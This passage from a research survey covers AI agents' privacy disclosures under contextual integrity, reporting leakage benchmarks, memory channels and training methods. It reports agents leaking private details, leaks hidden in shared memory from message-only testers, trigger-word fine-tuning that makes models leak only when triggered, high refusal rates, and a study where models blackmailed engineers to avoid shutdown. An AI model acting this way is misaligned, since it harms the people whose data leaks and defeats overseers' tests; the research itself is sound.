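A list of sensitive items cannot serve as a set of norms, since Alice's diagnosis may go to her insurer but not to her employer. Data minimization, or sharing only what a task requires, also fails because the task may be improper. If a manager asks an assistant to find out which employee has cancer, data minimization would allow the assistant to share the diagnosis because the task requires it.

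Laws can be stricter or looser than norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy, and communities can have expectations that no law reflects. Survey answers record people's preferences, which can conflict with a norm that serves everyone, such as doctors' duty to report certain diseases.

The ethical review has three levels. Suppose employers want assistants to tell them the general type of every illness so they can plan cover. Reviewers would first ask who gains and who loses, then how the change affects values such as fairness, and finally whether it serves the purposes of medicine and work. The review can approve an information flow that breaks an existing norm, so breaking a norm is only provisionally a violation.

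In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) found the same omission in human-computer interaction research, where studies use surveys to identify appropriate flows but rarely evaluate them.

### Checking a model against the ethical review

Part of the objection is about labels. A developer who tests an assistant against HIPAA gets evidence about whether it complies with HIPAA, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept such work as useful if nobody presents it as a test of privacy as contextual integrity defines it. It is harder to see how any specification could satisfy the fourth tenet.

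One way is to make the review part of the procedure. PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* distinguishes three results of comparing a flow with the norms: it conforms, it breaches a norm, or no norm covers it. A specification built on these could work as follows:

1. A named body reviews the norms for a context and publishes a dated list with its reasons.
2. The assistant may send anything that conforms to the list.
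3. If a message would breach a norm, or no norm covers it, the assistant holds it and refers the case to the body.
4. The body decides the case and revises the list if necessary.

A tester could check the assistant's part by giving it cases that the body has already classified and counting how often it wrongly sends or holds a message. The assistant's behavior cannot show whether the list of norms is legitimate. Suppose two clinics use the same model with the same list, which one adopted after a careful review and the other copied from an employer's wish list. Their assistants behave identically, so a tester cannot tell from the outputs which clinic reviewed its list. The fourth tenet therefore applies to the people who write the specification, and the model can at most meet that specification.

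A developer could let a model carry out the ethical review itself, but a tester could then only compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers, which are also open to influence. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (Tschantz and Nissenbaum, 2022) examines a NIST method for assessing privacy risks and identifies points where an analyst could use discretion to play down risks in the organization's interest.

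Some researchers have tried to derive norms mathematically. In a 2019 project report, Tschantz and Nissenbaum model a context as something like a Markov decision process, in which actions move a system between states of different value. A norm against telling employers about patients' illnesses could then be justified by the number of patients who would otherwise avoid their doctors. In *Contextual Integrity Games*, Wolff (2024) treats norms as games between the subject, sender and recipient, and argues that norms that can be described this way can be given an "indisputable" utilitarian justification.

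These models replace one input with another, because somebody must supply the values or payoffs used to calculate which norm is best. By 2023, Tschantz and Nissenbaum reported progress on how a context's purpose makes its norms legitimate, but said more work was needed on how contexts form and acquire their purposes. Norms also change. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* gives the example of a class discussion board whose privacy norms shift as online courses change education. The list in the procedure above therefore needs a date, since a test against last year's list may not apply to this year's.

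### Surveys of norms

Researchers usually learn what people consider appropriate through vignette surveys. They write a template with a slot for each parameter, fill it with many combinations of values, and ask people to rate the results. Comparing two vignettes that differ in one slot shows how much that parameter matters. In one survey about household devices, people found it considerably less acceptable for a fitness tracker to send recorded audio than exercise data.

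In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, again including Nissenbaum, translated people's expectations into rules that a program can check, written in the logic language Datalog. The paper uses "norms" to mean the expectations themselves. Shvartzshnaider rejected that equation in 2025, when he and Duddu called surveys only a starting point. His later position is more convincing as a reading of the theory, but the earlier work shows that survey answers can be turned into an exact specification.

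Averaging the answers can hide a conflict. On a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable), a vignette that half the respondents rate −2 and half rate 2 has an average of 0, the same as one that everyone rates 0. A rule based on the average would treat sharp disagreement and general indifference the same way.

### How a model's judgments shift with wording

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, propose a metric for comparing a model's judgments with an expected standard. Let A be the model's rating of a flow, T the expected rating and D a distance between them. The privacy bias delta is the average distance,

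Δ = E[D(A, T)].

The paper calculates this measure for seven models on 98 vignettes, with survey respondents' ratings as the reference T. Most models deviated from the respondents on a large share of the vignettes. T could also be a law or a true norm, and the measure would then mean something different. The paper acknowledges that substitutes for the true norm, such as a survey, may not reflect privacy norms.

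The experiment also used the plain difference between average ratings as D, so errors can cancel out. A model that is one point too permissive on half the vignettes and one point too strict on the other half has a mean difference of zero. Two of the models had a mean difference close to zero, but this is weak evidence that they agree with people.

Wording also affected the ratings. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu rephrased each question ten times and put the answer options in three different orders, which gave 33 versions of each vignette for most models. They set the temperature to zero, so random sampling did not cause the variation. Rephrasing changed the ratings substantially for every model except GPT-4o-mini, and reordering the options changed all seven models' ratings to some extent. None of the nine studies in their later review controlled for either effect.

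Their remedy is to keep a vignette only if a majority of its versions receive the same answer. This makes the model's stable answers easier to identify, but it discards the cases where the answer depends on wording. Those cases matter most for a specification of behavior, because Alice will phrase her request only one way.

A tester can detect this instability without knowing any norms. The order of the options has no bearing on whether an employer should learn a diagnosis, so a model whose answer changes with the order is wrong at least once. Requiring the answer to stay the same is a noninterference requirement with the order as the protected input, and a tester can check it by comparing runs that differ only in the order.

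### Disagreement and error

In 2026, Thornton and colleagues found similar instability even without rewording. They wrote labels for 105 synthetic clinic documents, giving each document's sensitivity and the roles that may receive it, and had a language model write the text to match. An ordinary program that enforced these labels made the intended decision for all 2,520 combinations of document and requester. They then had six models, in seven configurations, write the labels. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of the documents, but one configuration reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23%.

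The inconsistency between runs is stronger evidence of error than the mismatches with the list of permitted roles. The researchers chose those roles themselves, and another clinic might reasonably choose differently, so some of the mismatches could be disagreements about norms. Such disagreements can't explain why between 13 and 124 access decisions changed when the same configuration labeled the same documents five times with an identical request.

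The researchers also tested the models on 214 flows from HIPAA court cases, using the law as the standard. The most accurate configuration was right 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Those 11 answers were legally wrong, but whether the law's answers are also appropriate is a matter for the ethical review.

People disagree about appropriate disclosure too. Annotators for PrivacyAlign, a project on training models to handle such cases, agreed with each other only 78.4% of the time on yes-or-no judgments about leaks. At that rate, even a model that always gave the majority's answer would differ from a randomly chosen annotator at least 12% of the time. A developer who counted these differences as errors would be trying to use training to remove a disagreement between people.

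Where people disagree, a specification can adopt one answer on somebody's authority, accept either answer, or require the assistant to ask. For Alice's email, asking her is often best because her consent can change which norm applies. But asking Alice would not settle whether the assistant may mention a colleague's illness to explain why nobody can cover for her, since that information is about the colleague.

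## How often AI agents disclose what they should not

Once norms are written down, testers can measure how often an agent breaks them. They usually give the agent a task, place information it should withhold next to information it needs, and check what it sends. Researchers published several such benchmarks, based on contextual integrity, between June and November 2026. They all use invented people and data, and language models do most of the judging.

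### Where the norms come from

AgentCIScope, a benchmark by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), has 936 office tasks with 2,771 protected details. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email an engineering manager a short update on the job applicants. The agent has to read a document and an email thread that also mention one applicant's misdemeanor from 2017. The manager may learn each applicant's status but not the misdemeanor, and the agent has to work out this norm without being told.

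GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote the norms. For each case, it drew up a "contract" listing the protected details, the people who must not receive them, and other details sufficient for the task. Each protected detail had to belong to one of 39 types, such as salaries or diagnoses. The model then judged the disclosure in three roles, ranging from a person who guards their privacy closely to one who rarely worries about it. Guo and colleagues kept a protected detail only if the model judged its disclosure objectionable in all three roles. Another check compared the contract with the text of a privacy law, such as HIPAA.

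A human annotator agreed with 94% of the protected labels in a sample of 50 tasks. In one disagreement, the annotator thought hotel staff could use some of a guest's personal preferences to serve the guest better. Personal preferences were among the details that agents leaked most, so some of those leaks may reflect disagreement about the norm.

Other benchmarks use different settings. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) presents AgentCIBench, which tests agents that operate a user's calendar, messages and to-do list. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie et al., 2026) compares ways of giving an agent memory. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) studies agents that several colleagues share. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) introduces PrivacyBench, in which one agent works through a series of tasks for the same user.

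| Benchmark | Source of the norms | What counts as a leak | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCIScope | GPT-5.4, with the checks above | A protected detail reaches someone the contract excludes | GPT-5.4 |
| AgentCIBench | A language model that varied hand-written scenarios | The agent's output contains an item from a must-not-share list | A text-matching program and a language model |
| HEAMS | An earlier synthetic dataset | A drafted message reveals a forbidden detail, even in part | GPT-4o-mini |
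| PiSAs | The researchers' decision rules, based on regulations and procedures | An agent passes on a detail the decision does not need, or a detail reaches a user who may not see it | Two language models |
| PrivacyBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with automated checks | A fact reaches someone outside its list of permitted people | Gemini 3 Flash |

In PiSAs, human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the labels about what a task needs and 80.6% of those about who may see a detail. Goel and colleagues reused existing labels without checking them and did not compare their judge with humans. These checks do not replace the ethical review that contextual integrity requires, so a "leak" means a departure from the benchmark's norms, whether or not those norms are legitimate.

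### Rates on tasks chosen to provoke leaks

Guo and colleagues made their tasks hard on purpose. They had a language model reword each instruction using one of ten patterns the researchers had found in earlier leaks. None of the reworded instructions requires protected information, but each gives the agent a reason to include too much. In the recruiting task, the agent must write a complete and precise email that keeps the source's wording for anything that affects an applicant's standing. Other patterns call for a self-contained briefing or a template that colleagues can reuse. The researchers then ran every task on one agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in the open-source harness OpenClaw, and kept only the tasks on which it leaked.

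They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on the remaining tasks. The table shows seven of them.

| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 97% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 97% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
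| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 94% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These figures do not estimate how often the agents leak in ordinary use. Suppose the filtering agent leaks on 50 of 1,000 ordinary tasks, and a second agent leaks on 20 of those 50 and on no others. The second agent would leak on 40% of the tasks in a benchmark made of those 50, although it leaks on only 2% of ordinary tasks. The benchmark can also miss failures, because the filter drops every task on which only other agents would have leaked.

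The rates show that all 12 agents can leak information without an attacker, and they allow comparisons on identical tasks. The filter probably does not explain the gap of about 60 percentage points between the best and worst agents. Each rate describes a model and its harness together, since Claude Opus 5's rate was 11 points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

A fixed benchmark can also show trends. When Gupta and colleagues gave a single agent all the information and told it to protect privacy, Kimi K2.5 disclosed 49.5% of the details it should have withheld, and its successor, Kimi K3, disclosed 36.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed 24.8% and GPT-6 Astra 19.3%, but that difference could be due to chance.

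None of these rates is an upper limit for contexts the benchmark leaves out. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, 29.6% to 35.5%, applies only to tasks built like the benchmark's.

### Which details leak

Guo and colleagues found that the 12 agents leaked credit-card information in an average of 17.1% of cases, social security numbers in 29.4%, booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. Agents seem to protect the information that people conventionally treat as secret. This is a poor substitute for following contextual norms, because a hotel needs a guest's card number, while details of the booking can reveal an affair.

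PiSAs separates how sensitive a detail is from how relevant it looks. A single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task. It passed on 42.9% of the details that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed. An example of the last kind is "Avi has an oncology appointment from 10:00–11:00", when the agent needs to know only that Avi is busy then.

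Gupta and colleagues tried two remedies for such attached details. Adding a note that the details were sensitive lowered the leakage rate from 18.0% to 16.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Supplying a version of the fact without the private part lowered it to 4.9%. The second remedy requires somebody to decide in advance which part of each fact the task needs, as does a harness that passes on only Alice's dates.

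*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) counts any answer more specific than the permitted level as a leak, so "cancer" could be a leak where "a medical condition" would be acceptable. This definition also catches disclosures that avoid the record's exact words. Across eleven language models, the violation rate depended more on the task and the constraint than on the model. In AgentCIScope, the choice of model made a very large difference, so a ranking of models from one benchmark may not hold for another kind of disclosure.

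### Completing a task and disclosing appropriately

Every agent in AgentCIScope completed at least 93% of its tasks, but leak rates ranged from a third of tasks to nearly all. AgentCIBench, which tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios a few months earlier, had also found that agents which did the task well did not necessarily leak less. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything the recipient needed in 81% of scenarios and leaked in 14% of those it attempted. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything needed in 97% of scenarios but leaked in 98% of those it attempted.

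Goel and Gurevych report a correlation of 0.49 between completing tasks and leaking across all 15 agents. With so few agents, this is compatible with anything from no relation to a strong tendency for more capable agents to leak more. It does not support the hope that agents will become discreet simply by getting better at their tasks.

An agent can also have a low leakage rate because it refuses many tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked information in only 19% of the scenarios, but it refused 42% of them and leaked in 32% of those it attempted. A benchmark therefore has to measure usefulness as well as leakage.

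In most of these runs, Goel and Gurevych gave the agent the contents of the apps as text and asked for a single output. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 operate the apps itself, and it leaked in six of the 14 runs in which it produced an output. In one of those six, the user asked it to tell a colleague what remained on a to-do list, and it sent all 12 items, including those about the vet and the dry cleaner. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 67%, so the experiment confirms that the failure occurs in live use but gives only a rough estimate of how often.

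Average leakage in attempted scenarios fell from 52% to 16% for three models when the prompt required the agent to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. The agents also completed more tasks. In PrivacyBench, Staab and colleagues found that a general instruction to preserve privacy changed the share of tasks without a violation by only 3.2 percentage points at most. The models and tasks differed, but the first prompt probably worked better because it made the agent consider the particular flow of information.

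### Repeated runs and series of tasks

Repeated use can raise the risk of a leak. In the AgentCIScope benchmark, running each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one run and on 46% of tasks at least once in five runs. If each run of each task had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, five runs would produce at least one leak on 86% of tasks (1 − 0.675⁵). The agent must therefore leak almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others, so whether it leaks depends more on the task than on chance variation between runs.

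In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, sampling five answers per input gave mean violation rates within 0.6 points of those from always choosing the most probable token. But repetition gives an agent more chances to leak, even if its rate per answer stays the same. PiSAs counts a detail as leaked if it appears in any of three runs, a rule taken from the benchmark CIMemories, so its rates are higher than single-run averages would be.

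The risk of a leak accumulates much faster over different tasks. PrivacyBench has 986 series of about six tasks each, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 88.2% of the individual tasks without a detected violation, but only 51.6% of the series. Independent failures would give 0.882⁶, or 47%, close to the measured figure. Kimi K2 completed 68.1% of tasks and 13.0% of series without a detected violation, compared with 10% of series under independence. If failures are independent, an assistant that leaks in one task out of 100 has a 63% chance of leaking at least once in its first 100 tasks. A specification that limits the leak rate per message therefore also needs a limit for the whole period of use.

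Staab and colleagues used a planning procedure called PrivacyFlow to reduce the problem. The agent traces where each piece of information came from and estimates what the recipient could infer. This raised the share of series without a violation by 22 to 55 percentage points, though most models became less useful. The agent could also ask the user for approval. If disclosures the user approved count as acceptable, 98% of GPT-5.4's series were both private and reasonably useful. But GPT-5.4 asked in 89% of tasks, and the user was simulated by another model, which approved most plans. Alice would probably tire of being asked so often and start approving plans without reading them.

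### What memory adds

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can help Alice more, but it also has more information it could disclose. Goel and colleagues stored a set of facts in several memory systems and asked an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna to draft 729 messages. The table leaves out two systems whose results were similar to those of the other systems without a recall policy.

| Memory | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful and without a leak |
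|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 34% | 33% |
| Most recent entries, word for word | 69% | 95% | 29% |
| HippoRAG 2, which links facts in a graph | 72% | 95% | 27% |
| MilaMem, the researchers' prototype | 58% | 75% | 31% |
| MilaMem with a recall policy | 32% | 70% | 46% |

Memory made the agent far more helpful, but without a recall policy it did not increase the share of messages that were both helpful and free of leaks. Under the recall policy, a language model checks each retrieved fact and passes on sensitive ones only if the task clearly needs them. This filter cut leaks almost by half and lowered helpfulness by five points. Nobody validated the norms or the judge, so the differences between systems are more reliable than the absolute figures for each one.

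Stored information is also hard to withdraw. In a separate test of 100 requests to forget a fact, the best system, MilaMem, complied with 47 and the next best with 19. If Alice tells her assistant about her illness and later asks it to forget, the fact may well remain available for other tasks.

A memory shared among several users gives agents another channel through which they can disclose information. In one PiSAs experiment, each user had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents at first communicated only through messages. Gupta and colleagues then gave each agent a private memory and added a shared one that all the agents could read and write. The agents then sent about three messages per task instead of 13, and the share of inappropriate details in their messages fell from 9.0% to 7.7%.

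Without memory, 13.4% of the details that some user should not see reached that user's agent in messages. With memory, none did, but the shared store held 33.8% of those details. A tester who read only the messages would have concluded that privacy had improved.

A specification has to name every channel an observer can read. Suppose Alice's assistant shares memory with her manager's assistant. Alice's assistant could write the same email whatever her diagnosis, which would satisfy any bound on what emails reveal about it, but her manager's assistant could still read about her chemotherapy in a stored note.

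## Training models to follow disclosure norms

Training an agent to disclose less requires a signal, such as a score for each response, so someone has to turn the disclosure norm into a calculation. Researchers have tried using keyword lists, human judgments and a form of noninterference.

### A reward for the right words

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes the method, CI-RL, in detail. GPT-4 wrote 729 examples, each with a task, information the task requires and information the model should withhold. The prompt mixes the two kinds of information without labeling them and instructs the model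 to consider, before responding, whether sharing each item is appropriate.

A program then searches the response for keywords. If A is the set of required keywords and D the set of restricted ones, the reward is

R = (share of A that appears) − (share of D that appears),

or −1 if the response ignores the prescribed format. Suppose the email to Alice's employer requires four items, and the restricted ones are her diagnosis and her drug. An email that contains everything scores 0, as does one that contains nothing, so neither of these simple strategies pays. An email with all four required items and the diagnosis scores 0.5. So does an email with two required items and no restricted ones, though Alice would probably much prefer the second. Lan found that changing the weights in the formula shifts this balance.

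The researchers trained six open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 590 of the examples. They then tested the models on 73 others and measured the share of responses that contained every required keyword and no restricted one. This share rose for all six models, from 30% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 25% to 73% for Mistral-7B. Each figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points because the test set is small.

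They also tested four of the models on PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent reads a long record of tool calls, then takes a final action, such as sending an email. The training examples were much shorter and did not involve tools. The table gives the share of helpful responses that leaked sensitive information.

| Model | Original | With the reasoning prompt | After CI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
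| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9% | 31.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.4% |

Average helpfulness changed by at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the models did not improve just by refusing more often. The training carried over to a different kind of task, although most of Llama's improvement came from the prompt. About three in ten helpful responses still leaked private information.

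### What string matching leaves out

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the 729 examples in CI-RL's training data list the same value as both required and restricted. In nine more, a value on one list contains a value on the other. One hotel booking requires "250 attendees" as the number of participants and restricts "250 attendees" as a preparation note. Contextual integrity can treat these as different types of information, but a program that compares strings both rewards and penalizes the same words. About 10% of the restricted entries have four characters or fewer, such as "202", and could match unrelated text.

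Paraphrases cause errors in both directions. If "lymphoma" is on the restricted list, an email that mentions "cancer of the lymph nodes" avoids the penalty. If "six weeks" is on the required list, an email that says "a month and a half" loses part of its reward.

The sender, the recipient and the other parameters of contextual integrity affect the reward only through the lists, which GPT-4 wrote in advance. CI-RL therefore trains a model to follow GPT-4's judgments about what is appropriate. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the norms for its rule-based reward from HIPAA and the EU's GDPR and AI Act. Those norms have a public source, but under the four tenets of contextual integrity, the law cannot substitute for social norms.

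Lan calls the keyword reward simple and auditable but coarse. The PrivacyLens results are a good defense of it, since a different judge scored them without the keyword lists. But that benchmark has doubtful labels too. In one case from Tamber and colleagues, a user asks the agent to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the benchmark labels her available dates as sensitive.

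### Rewards from human judgments

PrivacyAlign uses people's judgments in place of keyword lists. Language models wrote 1,350 scenarios, and the researchers kept only those in which models leaked information. For each one, annotators compared two responses. They marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better one and explained why. The 599 annotators provided 3,516 annotations.

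In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to send a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food rations. One response gives the names, family sizes and registration numbers. The other adds medical notes about malnourished children. All three annotators preferred the response without the medical notes.

Annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time, but their agreement about omissions was only slightly better than chance. They marked omissions in just 16.5% of responses, so two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for leaks and 0.12 for omissions. Annotators saw the two responses but not the agent's tool calls, so they could easily miss a fact that both responses left out.

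Training uses these annotations as follows:

1. The model writes four responses to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the same model compares every pair. It first reads the two responses that people annotated for this prompt, along with their labels and explanations.
3. Each response receives its average margin over the other three as its reward.
4. The program subtracts up to four points from a response that is less than half as long as the annotated ones, so that the model can't avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

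Without the annotations, the untrained models were close to chance at predicting which response people preferred, and training with their scores as the reward made the agents worse.

Tamber and colleagues also tried a separate reward model, trained to predict leak labels and people's preferences, and they ran CI-RL with its original data. The table gives the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 200 new scenarios, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

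| Model | Leaks | Omissions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Separate reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Reward that reads the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 without this training | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

The separate reward model reduced leaks the most but increased omissions by nine points. The researchers had left omissions out of its training because annotators marked them too rarely, and the agent learned to withhold more than it should. The reward computed from the annotations gave the highest share of responses with neither leaks nor omissions for all three trained models, but two thirds of Nemotron's responses still had at least one of these faults.

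The comparison with CI-RL is probably somewhat biased toward the new method, because the judges that scored the test also read human annotations and CI-RL was trained on different scenarios. On PrivacyLens, which neither method used for training, the new method lowered Nemotron's leak rate from 49% to 38% but lowered the rates of two Qwen models by only about two percentage points.

Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment partly defines privacy violations, as well as detecting them. They also warn that combining annotations into one reward can hide legitimate disagreement. A model that follows the majority may disclose something that Alice would have kept private.

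### Noninterference as a training target

*It Takes Two* (2026) starts from a formal definition inspired by differential privacy. Let T be the task, A the information that the response may use and D the information that it may not. Besides completing the task, an ideal policy π satisfies

π(y | A, D, T) = π(y | A, T) for every response y.

This is probabilistic noninterference, with prompts that contain D and prompts that lack it as neighbors. If the equality holds for two diagnoses, the emails for each have the same distribution as emails written without any diagnosis, and so the same distribution as each other.

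The paper measures how far a model is from this ideal by generating responses with it from the full record and calculating, at each token, the KL divergence between the model's probabilities with D and without D. The sum of these divergences over a response, averaged across responses, equals the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole responses, so it is zero only if the equality holds exactly for that prompt.

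When the researchers trained a model to minimize this quantity directly, it disclosed less but also left out much of the information its tasks needed. Removing the diagnosis from the record does not teach the model which of the remaining facts belong in the email.

Their method, SelfCI, therefore uses two targets. The model first writes explanations of why each allowed item helps with the task and why each disallowed item should stay out. The labels come from CI-RL's dataset, so the model only has to justify decisions that GPT-4 has already made. One copy of the model then reads the explanations for sharing, and another reads those for withholding. These copies are the teachers. The student sees neither set of explanations, and training moves its probabilities toward those of both teachers by minimizing

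λ · KL(π, π_share) + (1 − λ) · KL(π, π_withhold),

with λ = 0.5. For fixed teachers, the best possible student gives each token a probability proportional to

π_share^λ · π_withhold^(1−λ).

Suppose the next word must be "lymphoma" or "treatment". The sharing teacher gives "lymphoma" a probability of 40%, and the withholding teacher gives it 0.1%. The formula gives it 2.5%, compared with about 20% for a plain average. The formula makes a word likely only if neither teacher assigns it a very low probability.

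SelfCI and CI-RL were compared on seven models with four to eight billion parameters, using CI-RL's training examples for both. On CI-RL's test, SelfCI gave every model its highest share of responses that included all the required information and none of the restricted information. For Qwen3-4B, that share was 26% before training, 27% after CI-RL and 57% after SelfCI. On PrivacyLens, the same model's leak rate fell from 41% to 38% with CI-RL and to 32% with SelfCI.

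SelfCI also had the lowest average divergence of the methods measured on Qwen2.5-7B, so training moved the model toward the formal definition. But the definition requires equality for every prompt, and a low average over test prompts cannot establish that.

### Disclosures that accumulate

A low disclosure rate per message can still expose much of a person's life over time. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) test this in *CIMemories* with ten invented users, each with about 147 remembered facts and 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a bank. They take every fact that the model should withhold in at least one task and measure the share that it reveals at least once where it should not. Violation@5 is this share when the model writes five responses per task.

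The measure is deliberately strict, because a single improper disclosure in any response counts. With one response per task, GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five responses per task, the figure reached 25.1%.

*It Takes Two* used the benchmark to test Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After 48 tasks, Violation@5 was about 26% for the original model and 21% with CI-RL, but stayed below 5% with SelfCI. The difference is much larger than on PrivacyLens, and it suggests that SelfCI made improper disclosure rare across many recipients, not just less frequent in a typical message.

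Mireshghallah and colleagues also measure usefulness by calculating completeness, the average share of necessary facts that a response includes. GPT-4o had the lowest Violation@5 of the eight models they compared, at 15%, but also the lowest completeness, at 44%. Qwen3-32B reached 58% completeness and revealed 69% of the facts it should have withheld. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced both its violations and its completeness.

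GPT-5 also supplied the norms by labeling each fact in three roles, much as GPT-5.4 later did for AgentCIScope. The benchmark counts only facts that received the same label in all three roles. The original labels are not public, so Tamber and colleagues generated new ones with GPT-5.5 and the same instructions. Under one of these labels, an employee had to tell a performance review committee about having had no absences "since becoming sober". Another model then judges what each message reveals and counts a fact only if the message states it in full, so a strong hint about Alice's diagnosis would not count as a violation.

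### Fine-tuning that undoes contextual privacy

Developers often fine-tune a model again for a new job. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde et al., 2026) shows that this can make the model much worse at judging which disclosures are appropriate, even when the new training data contain no privacy violations.

In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned six models on 3,000 requests to an office assistant. One version of the data showed an assistant that used emails and files whenever they seemed relevant, without asking. The other showed an assistant that solved the same tasks equally well but asked for permission first. The researchers then asked the models to choose the appropriate action in PrivacyLens scenarios. Training on the first version reduced accuracy by an average of 70% relative to the original models, and by 98% for GPT-4o-mini. Training on the second version reduced it by less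 than 1.5%.

Ordinary datasets had smaller but still substantial effects. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same conversations with invented demographic details about the user | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints internal variables for debugging | 20.2% | 18.8% |

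Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems had almost no effect, so fine-tuning itself is not the cause. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model learns from the harmful datasets to treat any information it can access as available for use. The debugging code is the most surprising case because it involves no people.

Standard evaluations did not detect the problem. After fine-tuning on empathetic conversations or customer support, scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out malicious requests, changed by at most 2%. Scores on a test of common-sense knowledge stayed the same or improved.

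The researchers also trained models to switch between the two kinds of assistant depending on whether the prompt began with a trigger word. These models behaved normally without the word and leaked far more with it, so a privacy test would miss the change unless it included the trigger.

Changing the data helped only partly. For empathetic conversations, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most harmful to the model's internal representation of privacy reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 24% to 15%. When half of the office-assistant data showed the assistant asking for permission, the drop was 65% instead of 98%.

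These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models that had not been trained with CI-RL or SelfCI, so they do not measure how well either method's effects would last. But they give a developer good reason not to assume that a Violation@5 below 5% will hold after further training. The figure applies to one set of weights on one collection of tasks, so the developer has to measure it again whenever the weights change. Fine-tuning the model cannot weaken a harness that withholds Alice's diagnosis from it.

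### How far the training generalizes

A model trained to follow a norm may follow it only in situations that resemble its training examples. Anthropic studied this problem for other kinds of behavior in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The test used fictional dilemmas in which AI models had sometimes taken harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on similar dilemmas improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. Training them to give people thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas worked better. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the models also did better in a separate assessment.

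The same examples can also teach different rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A thousand emails to employers that leave out a diagnosis would fit both "Employers should not learn a diagnosis without consent" and "Never mention an illness". A model that learned the second rule would fail when Alice's insurer needed her diagnosis.

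Like the advice that worked better for Kutasov and colleagues, SelfCI's explanations give the model reasons along with the correct answers. Replacing the explanations with plain lists of allowed and disallowed items lowered the share of fully correct responses from 57% to 45% for Qwen3-4B and from 55% to 52% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The test examples were of the same kind as the training data, so this comparison shows that reasons improve the training signal but not that they help a model apply a norm in unfamiliar contexts.

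## What a partial formal guarantee is worth

A partial guarantee is a proved statement that covers only some of the desired behavior or holds only under stated assumptions. A harness provides one when it withholds Alice's diagnosis while the model writes to her employer. This guarantee doesn't cover the insurance claim, because the model needs the diagnosis to write it.

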